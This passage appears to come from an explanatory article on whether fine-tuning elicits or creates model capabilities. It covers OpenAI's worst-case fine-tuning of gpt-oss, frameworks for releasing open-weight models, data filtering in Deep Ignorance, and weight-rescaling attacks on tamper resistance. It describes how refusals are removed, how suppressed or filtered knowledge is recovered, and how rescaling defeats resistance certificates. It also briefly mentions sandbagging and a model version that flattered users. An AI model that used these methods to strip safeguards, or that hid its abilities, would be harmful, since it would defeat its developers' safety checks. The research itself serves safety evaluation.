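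A small EDL does not prove that the skill was there before training. Suppose someone trains a model to give the four-digit code of a particular safe. The code was not in the original model's training data, and the model gives all 10,000 possibilities the same probability, so its loss is 13.3 bits. One example might bring the loss close to zero. The EDL is then about 13 bits, less than in the gradual run, and the EDL per example falls from the start, just as in elicitation. Yet the model could only have learned the code from this training. EDL measures how much information the training had to supply, and the paper warns that it does not measure knowledge.

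### How little training is enough

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the companion experiments, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had a skill, a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a model a skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

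This would be circular if the small number of bits were the only evidence that the skill was already there, so the experimenters first trained a skill into the model. In *Excess Description Length*, after a model had learned multiplication in operator notation, a task that had previously needed teaching took 10 to 100 times less information and showed the pattern of elicitation. As with a password lock, the experimenters know the skill is present. They also shuffled the answers at random, which brought the EDL close to zero, as it should.

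*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts trained parameters instead of bits. It measures how much of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one closes when only a few randomly chosen parameters are trained. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and closing 95% of it took between a few thousand and some tens of thousands. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

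If each trained parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 of them can hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. Hardly any general skill would fit in that space, so where training so few parameters closed half the gap, the improvement must have relied mostly on what the original weights already contained. Ten thousand parameters could hold 20,000 characters, or several pages of notes, so training could have added more of the capability behind the 95% figure.

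The starting model also matters a great deal. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 32-billion-weight model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion models gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out data improved. A measure based on loss, such as EDL, could therefore suggest that a small model had learned something useful when its test score had not improved. A very small adapter, with 0.03% as many trainable weights, also produced large gains in the 32-billion-weight model, so the larger model's advantage was not simply more room to store new information.

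These results partly answer the objection. The same few examples helped one model and not the others, so the examples alone cannot explain the improvement. The largest model could become much better at reasoning from just 29 solutions, and this was true of it before anyone trained it on them.

### One constant vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues studied what the changed part of a fine-tuned model does. They left all the original weights unchanged and added a trained vector to the activations after each layer. After training, the vector is the same for every question and every word position, so it cannot compute anything about a particular question. If the model answers two questions differently, the original weights must have computed the difference.

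The experiment covered 18 models and 17 tasks, including common-sense questions, topic classification and professional exams. The comparison method was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights whose effect can vary with the input.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.620 |
| One constant vector per layer | 0.746 |
| LoRA | 0.745 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.718 |

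For the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the constant vectors contain about 40,000 trained numbers and the LoRA contains 9.2 million. Each set of vectors helped with its own task but hardly changed average accuracy on the other 16, and random vectors of the same length did no better.

Much of the average gain came from tasks where the model may mainly have needed to learn which labels to use. Accuracy at sorting encyclopedia entries by topic rose from 0.511 to 0.985, while accuracy on medical exam questions rose only from 0.508 to 0.543. All the methods also had short training runs. Fine-tuning all the weights for 500 steps did worse than the constant vectors, but that could change with much more training.

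Gröger and colleagues also took LoRAs they had already trained and kept only the part of each one's effect that was the same for every input. That part preserved 85% of the gain on the 17 tasks. It preserved 92% on simple transformations the models could already perform, such as repeating the last word of the input, but only 74% on a letter cipher and a lookup table with arbitrary entries. Pretraining could not have supplied the table's entries, so the models had to learn them during fine-tuning.

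Without the shared part, the LoRAs kept between 61% and 84% of their gain on the 17 tasks, depending on the removal method. Either part alone could therefore produce most of the improvement.

A constant vector can store new facts as well as bring out existing skills. When Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors directly on the arbitrary tables, the vectors did as well as LoRA on small tables and could hold about 200 entries. Performance on inputs outside the training data distinguished the new facts from existing skills. In one test, the table assigned a word to each letter of the alphabet, and the training examples covered only eight letters. The model correctly answered 28% of questions about those letters and 0.1% of questions about the other eighteen. By contrast, eight examples of a style or language gave 59% of the improvement that eighty gave on questions the model had never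 seen.

As a working test, the researchers propose checking whether a constant vector also helps on inputs that were not in the training data. If it does, it has brought out something the model could already do. If it helps only on the training items, the model has memorised them. The test is easy to apply to a table, where each entry is either in the training data or not. It would be harder to apply to chemistry, where a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

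The same study includes an example of a small amount of training adding a capability. Pythia-12B is an openly published model with saved copies from different stages of pretraining. After 2.1 billion tokens, neither two demonstrations in the prompt nor constant vectors could get it to answer reliably in any of 40 non-Latin scripts. LoRAs trained on 160 questions per script succeeded in 39 or 40 of the scripts. Once pretraining had passed 170 billion tokens, constant vectors succeeded in 32 to 39. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the early LoRAs added something the model still lacked.

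These results show that an evaluator could get a score of zero from both prompting and constant vectors, and that 160 examples could then change the result almost completely. They do not show that the model could write good Thai, because the scoring checked only that answers used the right script and were not too short or repetitive.

Other skills were much harder to add. After 105 billion tokens of pretraining, neither LoRA nor constant vectors could get OLMo-2-7B, another open model with saved copies, to score higher on expert exam questions than always giving the most common answer would, but after 449 billion tokens both could. The short training runs failed on the earlier copy because it had not yet learned enough.

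### When is a capability within reach?

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on a model's "accessible support", the behaviours it can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes some of these behaviours more likely, while creation adds behaviours the model could not previously produce within those budgets. Mere possibility would be too weak a standard because almost any text has some tiny probability under a language model.

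A large jump in the score can still be elicitation. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the trainer rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is the original probability of response y, q(y) the new one, R(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer has an original probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 96%. Someone who had tried the original model a few times would think that training had created the skill.

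To check, a tester can sample the original model more often. Three thousand attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one correct answer, while a hundred have only about a 10% chance. The same training run might therefore look like elicitation to a tester who makes three thousand attempts and like creation to one who makes a hundred. Li and Liu accept this, saying that what is accessible depends on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the compute budget. They offer the concept as a diagnostic aid, with no single way to estimate it.

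Li and Liu also describe behaviours behind a barrier, where success requires a long series of unlikely steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it would complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. With a reliable check after every step, it would need only 40 tries at single steps on average. Li and Liu place such discoveries closer to creation, because search and checking change how the model arrives at an answer. But a step-by-step checker can be part of a scaffold, so "creation" in their sense does not always require new weights, and a ceiling for fixed weights might already have to cover its use.

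Philosophers have worked on a similar question about people since at least the early twentieth century, when G. E. Moore analysed ability in terms of what someone would do if they chose to. In the simplest version, a person can do something if she would succeed when she tried. This can be adapted to models if trying is taken to require very little. A model is trying to add 23 and 34 if its answer changes when 23 becomes 24 but stays the same when someone rewords the question. If the prompt tells it to answer 57 whatever the question, the model gets the sum right without adding, so its answer is no evidence that it can add. A model has an ability if it reliably succeeds when it tries under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt.

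Such an account helps explain how safety training can make a model attempt harmful tasks less often while leaving it just as good at them when it does. A harder case is a model so thoroughly trained to refuse that no prompt can get it to try. It might still succeed if it tried, so under the simple version it has an ability that no user can reach by prompting. Someone who can fine-tune the model may still be able to reach it.

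The two approaches can disagree about rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the solution is within its accessible support when the sampling budget is large enough. On the philosophical account, the model lacks the ability because it does not succeed reliably, unless other conditions would make it reliable. Under either approach, a fine-tuned model's success does not always count as the original's. At most, success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability, and the amount of training needed can roughly measure how hard the ability was to bring out.

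### Why a risk ceiling has to cover cheap teaching

It is tempting to assume that hidden capabilities are cheap to reach and new ones expensive. The experiments include exceptions in both directions.

| | Reached with little training | Not reached in the training tried |
|---|---|---|
| Capability already present | Ordinary password-locked models, sometimes after one demonstration | Some circuit-broken models, although the password still worked |
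| Capability not yet present | Small lookup tables; non-Latin scripts early in pretraining | Expert exam questions early in pretraining |

A developer who shows that a capability was absent from the original model has therefore not shown that it is expensive to add.

The distinction helps in estimating what an attacker would need. Harmless examples may be enough to bring out a hidden skill, as they often were with password-locked models. New facts must be supplied in training, and an attacker who has to provide every entry of a table gains little from a model that repeats them. But teaching can also build on what the model already knows. In the script experiments, another model generated the training answers, and the resulting LoRAs worked on new questions. A developer should ask how easy it is to obtain suitable training data and how far the skill would extend beyond it.

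The distinction also matters when assessing the risk from customers who can only send prompts, or from a misaligned model that cannot retrain itself. Neither can use a skill the model would first have to learn through fine-tuning, so counting such skills would exaggerate the risk.

Redwood Research lists training a model on the dangerous task itself as a common elicitation method. The resulting score includes both what the model could already do and what it learned from the training. As in the sandbagging audit, a developer can record the higher score without separating the two.

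The different-model objection is therefore correct about a ceiling for fixed weights, but not about a ceiling for a budget, which is a claim about the other models someone could make within that budget. In the earlier invented example, the engineer reached 80% for $5,000. That result disproves a 50% ceiling for that budget, whether the training revealed the skill or taught it.

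## OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss to estimate its worst case

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could download and fine-tune them, so before the release OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to make that model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity by fine-tuning it.

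### The attacker and the budget

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines a capability level called High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left this out because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

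OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The obstacle to training one would probably be skill more than money, since training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

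To simulate an attacker, the team further trained a near-final copy of the model with the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making it worse at general science questions. They also gave it specialist training in each field.

### Biology

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added training data for that skill.

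OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The version of o3 it used does not refuse requests. One of the four main tests was new. For this test, scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online, with three questions about each, so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

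| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Above the 20% expert baseline | Below | About level with all three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Above a strong expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Below the 54% expert baseline | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
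| Errors in unpublished procedures | Below a strong expert (36.4%) | Below | Above all three |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with web access.

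Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is the safer error when deciding whether a release adds risk.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

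The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). None of the models tested, including o3, completed any of the simulated attacks unaided.

In biology, most of the improvement had come from removing refusals and adding web access. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and web access helped little with them. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and found something helpful in only 4%. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more hacking practice changed little. The fine-tuned model mostly failed by managing its time badly, mishandling tools or giving up too soon. A better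 scaffold can sometimes fix such failures, and the scaffolds Wallace and colleagues used were fairly simple.

They also fine-tuned the model on successful solutions from a stronger model, and had it choose among several possible actions at each step. Neither method added more than four points. To estimate the effect of many more attempts, they fitted the curve

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that resemble each other. With α = 1 this is the usual formula for independent attempts. With α = 0.5, a hundred attempts would count as only ten. The fitted curve reached 75% of the professional challenges at 367 attempts.

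Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate. If it is roughly right, an attacker who could check each attempt might exceed a 75% ceiling without further training. They think many attempts could be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live network.

### The decision to release

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they marked most urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging laboratory procedures and a new test based on unpublished procedures. It declined to rerun every evaluation with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain.

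METR (2025) describes the scope of its review as intentionally narrow. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. The review probably improved the tests, but METR did not independently repeat them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing model performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights, but they accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

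### What the tests established

Write b for the best score the team obtained, and M(B) for the highest score anyone could reach with budget B. Leaving sampling error aside, the tests established that

b ≤ M(OpenAI's budget).

A ceiling at b for attackers would require

M(attacker's budget) ≤ b.

The second inequality is an assumption, and it could be false even if the attacker had a smaller budget than OpenAI, because OpenAI may have missed a better way to use its own. OpenAI's model card describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but says the hacking scores are probably lower bounds. The study therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, which OpenAI offers as an estimate of the upper bound for adversaries with no more skill or compute than its own team.

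The quality of this estimate depends on whether OpenAI's team was at least as capable as the adversaries, which is Redwood Research's condition for a red team. OpenAI has a good case that its team met this condition in biology, where the High level concerns help for novices. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have.

The case is weaker in cybersecurity, because the team expects most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations. A government hacking agency could have better training data than OpenAI's, which included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also did not try further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, though an attacker with a suitable collection might.

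Publishing the weights also lets thousands of machine-learning researchers try a wider range of data, training methods and scaffolds than any red team could, and one of them may find something that OpenAI's team missed.

### Testing again after release

Redwood Research argues that a test team can read the same published research as a lone terrorist, so repeating the tests with newer methods should keep the team at least as capable as that attacker. A developer retesting a closed model can also leave a margin by choosing conditions somewhat more favourable to the attacker than current ones.

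*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew a closed model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could repeat its fine-tuning of gpt-oss with newer methods, but it could then only warn people about the result. A decision to publish weights therefore has to depend partly on a forecast of how much fine-tuning and scaffolds will improve.

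Comparisons with other open models also go out of date. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for the previous best open model, according to the news site TechInformed. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to Forkast, another news site. The simulation was not one of OpenAI's five, so the results are not directly comparable. Moonshot has since published the weights, and a hacker choosing an open model today would have little reason to start with gpt-oss.

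This makes the gpt-oss release less important to attackers than it was in 2025, but it also reveals a weakness in judging each release only by what it adds. If each new model is allowed to beat the best existing one by two points, ten releases can add twenty points without any one looking like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider a model's absolute level of risk.

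### How often developers run such tests

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the ten most-downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025, counting one family per organisation. Only OpenAI's documentation included tests of what the model could do after deliberate tampering. As far as the researchers knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They caution that other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

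At least one developer has since reported a similar test. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with refusals suppressed, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks involving cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fine-tuned models did about as well as existing open models, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

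Thinking Machines presents the Inkling test as a study of worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes only removed refusals. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. The Inkling test is therefore good evidence of what an attacker could do by removing the safeguards, but weaker evidence of what one could do by also training the model in a specialist field.

### The November 2026 risk framework

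In November 2026, the Chinese AI company Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI published recommendations for open models near the frontier that would make tests like OpenAI's standard. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say developers should assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. They call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release, and ask developers to give auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal states.

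They also want the tests to cover other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another or removing some of its weights. OpenAI's study covered little of this, since it relied mainly on reinforcement learning.

The framework describes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who never change the weights to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else, so a developer cannot assume that someone without fine-tuning skills is limited to the model as released.

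The test results should help to place a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning.
- **Yellow:** The developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first.
- **Red:** The developer should suspend the release.

Tse and colleagues think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw access. By that standard, evidence that fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3, a closed model below High, would not be enough to show that publishing its weights was safe.

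Strictly speaking, tampering tests such as OpenAI's study raise the lower bound on what outsiders could extract, though the framework describes them as providing "tighter upper bounds".

Developers should also retest after a material change to the model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Once the weights are public, outsiders can make similar changes without telling anyone. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend the release, so the framework can only recommend measures elsewhere.

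## Models trained without dangerous material, and how fast they learn it

Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer may prefer to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. It can filter that material out of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tested this with hazardous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data, and then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Of the models discussed so far, the filtered ones seem most likely to lack a capability altogether rather than hide it, as a password-locked model does.

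### Filtering biology out of pretraining

The filter flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. The strong version removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weak version does the same for most of the training, but in the last eleventh it restores flagged documents that a small classifier labels harmless. Filtering increased the computation used by less than 1%.

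O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on harmless biology related to biological weapons. Many of its questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and for 32% of the questions, three large models all picked the right answer when shown only the options. The researchers dropped those questions. They also made a harder version that presents each option separately and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

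| Model | Exam with options shown | Exam without options shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score 25%. The filtered models scored about that when they weren't shown the answer options and nine or ten points higher when they were, perhaps because the options still contained some clues or because ordinary biology was enough to answer some questions.

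### Absent or only hidden?

A filtered model might also score badly because it has seen too few multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 such questions, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained two points, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap between them.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their suppressed knowledge, but the filtered models did not improve. If the filtered models had also been suppressing intact knowledge, this training would probably have brought some of it out.

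The filtered models could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and when they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the filtered models still do not possess the knowledge, because the prompt supplies it. But an attacker could also supply it by connecting the model to a search engine. Adding circuit-breaking to the filtered models made them worse at using the abstracts, but no model the researchers tested withstood the abstracts combined with fine-tuning.

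### What fine-tuning recovered

The main test was to fine-tune the models on papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

EleutherAI's blog post about the study, *Deep Ignorance*, calls this tamper resistance rather than "tamper-robustness" because the team did not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. Casper made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford press release (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That goes further than the experiments support, because the filtered models did acquire some of the knowledge.

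The result is a ceiling only for a small training budget. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much training, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They also note that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and exams reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

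The apparent resistance also depends on what the experimenters measure. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data of much smaller models. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. A filtered model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. This is probably partly because a model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, and the unfiltered model had not had this extra training. Predicting the papers well is therefore easier than knowing the medicine.

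Glarou and Jaggi also tried adding occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the requirement about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

### The same function with different weights

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues at Dalhousie University and elsewhere challenge the idea that missing information makes a model slow to learn. Their argument is based on function-preserving rescaling, a change to the weights that leaves every output the same but alters how the model responds to further training.

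A network with two weights is enough to show how it works:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x).

If w₁ is positive, the output is w₁w₂x for positive x and zero otherwise, so only the product of the weights matters. The weights (1, 1) and (0.01, 100) both have a product of 1, so no test of the outputs could distinguish them.

Now suppose someone wants to double the output, which requires a product of 2. Starting from (1, 1), the nearest weights that achieve this are (√2, √2), at a distance of

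√2 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.59.

Changing the first weight in (0.01, 100) to 0.02 doubles the function, so the doubled function is at most 0.01 away. That is at least 58 times nearer than it is to the first set of weights, although both sets compute the same function. A ceiling covering all weights within a distance of 0.1 would therefore include the doubled function for the second set but not for the first.

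Rescaling also changes the speed of training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and in this network the effect of w₁ is proportional to w₂. Take the input x = 1, a target output of 2, and the error ½(f(1) − 2)². With a step size of 0.0001, the first update from (0.01, 100) adds

0.0001 × 100 = 0.01

to w₁ and almost nothing to w₂. The product is then 2, so the network has learned the task in one update. From (1, 1), the same update adds only 0.0001 to each weight. Getting the output to 1.99 takes about 13,000 updates.

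An attacker starting from (1, 1) could also finish training in one update by raising the step size to 0.414. This is less reliable in a large model, because rescaling makes some weights change faster and others slower, while a single step size applies to all of them. A step size large enough for the slow weights may be far too large for the fast ones.

### Recovery time and what a certificate can promise

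Rosati and colleagues define a model's recovery time as the number of updates a given attack needs before the average error on the attacker's data falls to a chosen level. They define a certificate as a number, computed from the released model, that is guaranteed not to exceed the recovery time. A certificate of 5,000 means the attack needs at least 5,000 updates.

Many natural certificates would ignore rescaling. One based only on a model's outputs would give (1, 1) and (0.01, 100) the same number, since their outputs are identical. With the step size of 0.0001, that number could not be more than 1, because the second version learns in one update. The promise would be nearly worthless for the first version too, although it actually needs about 13,000 updates. In general, if B is a certificate that stays the same under rescaling, then

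B ≤ the shortest recovery time among all the rescaled versions.

Such a certificate could still be useful if even the fastest version were slow. But a developer cannot establish that by timing an attack on the released version, because the attacker can rescale the weights before training, which takes one pass through the affected weights and no data.

The same limit applies to certificates based on how much information a model contains. Rosati and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a filter removes a set of documents completely, and nothing else in training depends on them, the mutual information between those documents and the final weights is zero. Rescaling the weights leaves it at zero, because anyone could reverse the rescaling and recover the original weights.

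They illustrate this with a small language model they had trained to forget two categories of news. The model took 280 updates to relearn them without rescaling and 25 with it. They tried three step sizes and reported the fastest result for each version, so a badly chosen step size is a less likely explanation for the difference, but the comparison was a single run.

### Rescaling the filtered model

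Rosati and colleagues then tested the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Part of a language model's attention calculation multiplies two sets of weights together, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the outputs unchanged. The researchers rescaled the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly. They fine-tuned each version on exam questions for 293 updates and held back 100 questions to test whether it had learned anything more general. The table gives averages from three runs, with the median in the last column.

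| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling closed the whole gap on the training questions and nine of the fifteen points on the held-out questions. The remaining six points are hard to interpret because, with 100 questions, sampling error alone is about five points for each score, and all the runs used the same questions.

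The last row shows that slow learning does not require filtering. The unfiltered model had seen all the hazardous biology, yet after rescaling it learned more slowly than the filtered model did in its original form. (Whether such slowness would be any use as a defence is a separate question, since an attacker can rescale the model back.)

Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning that the results depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the developers released. Later in the paper they limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, which is closer to what the experiment supports. They did not test an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster. If rescaling speeds up that model as well, the gap in learning speed could return. Measuring what filtering contributes would require comparing the fastest-learning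 version of each model.

Their attack also differed from the original. They trained on exam questions for 293 updates, while O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 10,000 updates. Their exam still included the guessable questions. Llama 3.3, a much larger model, scored 55% when it saw only the answer options, so the rescaled model's 54% may partly come from learning what correct answers look like.

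However, the source of the improvement doesn't matter for a ceiling on the exam score. Before any fine-tuning, the unfiltered model scored 53% on the full exam and the strongly filtered one scored 40%. If a developer had claimed that the filtered model would stay well below 53% after a few hundred updates, the claim would have held for the model in its original form, which reached 45%. It would have failed for the rescaled version, which takes almost no effort to make and reached about the same score as the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning.

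### Learning in one step from no information

These experiments leave open whether a model with no information about a task must learn it slowly. Rosati and colleagues show that it doesn't always have to, by constructing such a model that learns the task in one update.

The input x is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the correct answer is x itself. The model's output is ax, where a is its only weight for this task. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. On every example, the error is

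½(ax − x)² = ½(a − 1)²,

because x² = 1. At a = 0 the slope of the error is −1. One update with a step size of 1 therefore changes a from 0 to 1, and the model is right every time.

The model could also have other weights, trained entirely on safe data, that do something useful. Its weights would then contain no information about the excluded examples, and its output none about the answers, but it would still learn the task in one update. A certificate that covers this attack and applies to every model with zero information therefore cannot guarantee that learning the task takes more than one update.

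A small change to the construction can give the opposite result. Let the output be abx, where a and b are weights. If the developer releases a = 0 and b = 1, one update again produces a perfect model. If both weights are zero, changing either one alone doesn't affect the output, so gradient descent never changes them, though an attacker could still change them by hand. Both versions always output zero and contain no information about the task, yet under gradient descent one learns it in a single update and the other never does.

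A model's weights can also contain information that has little effect on its behaviour. In another of their constructions, a model with a single weight is trained on one harmful example, whose answer is −1 or +1, among many safe ones whose answer is 0. With a training step size of 0.5, the harmful example moves the weight to −0.5 or +0.5, and each later safe example halves it. After ten safe examples, the weight is about 0.0005 from zero. The harmful answer can still be read exactly from the weight's sign, but the model has to relearn almost as much as if it had never been trained on the harmful example.

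None of this shows that a real filtered model can learn dangerous biology in one update. The constructed model learns so fast because its input already contains the answer, which it only has to pass to its output. A language model that has learned general biology well may be in a partly similar position for some questions, but not for facts that can't be inferred from what it has learned.

Recovery time also measures only the number of updates needed once the attacker has the training data. In the earlier example of a safe's code, a single update might be enough, but only for an attacker who already knows the code. Filtering can therefore make a capability hard to add even when the training is quick. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that data would be the main obstacle, and Rosati and colleagues' results do not contradict it. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering can still be useful,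 but they object to treating missing information as a guarantee by itself.

### What the *Deep Ignorance* authors say now

In an autumn post, O'Brien (2026) writes that data filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and worries that his paper gave "a too rosy picture" of it. He cites two attacks the paper had already identified, fine-tuning a filtered model on the missing material and putting that material in the prompt. He does not discuss rescaling, so the post does not answer Rosati and colleagues.

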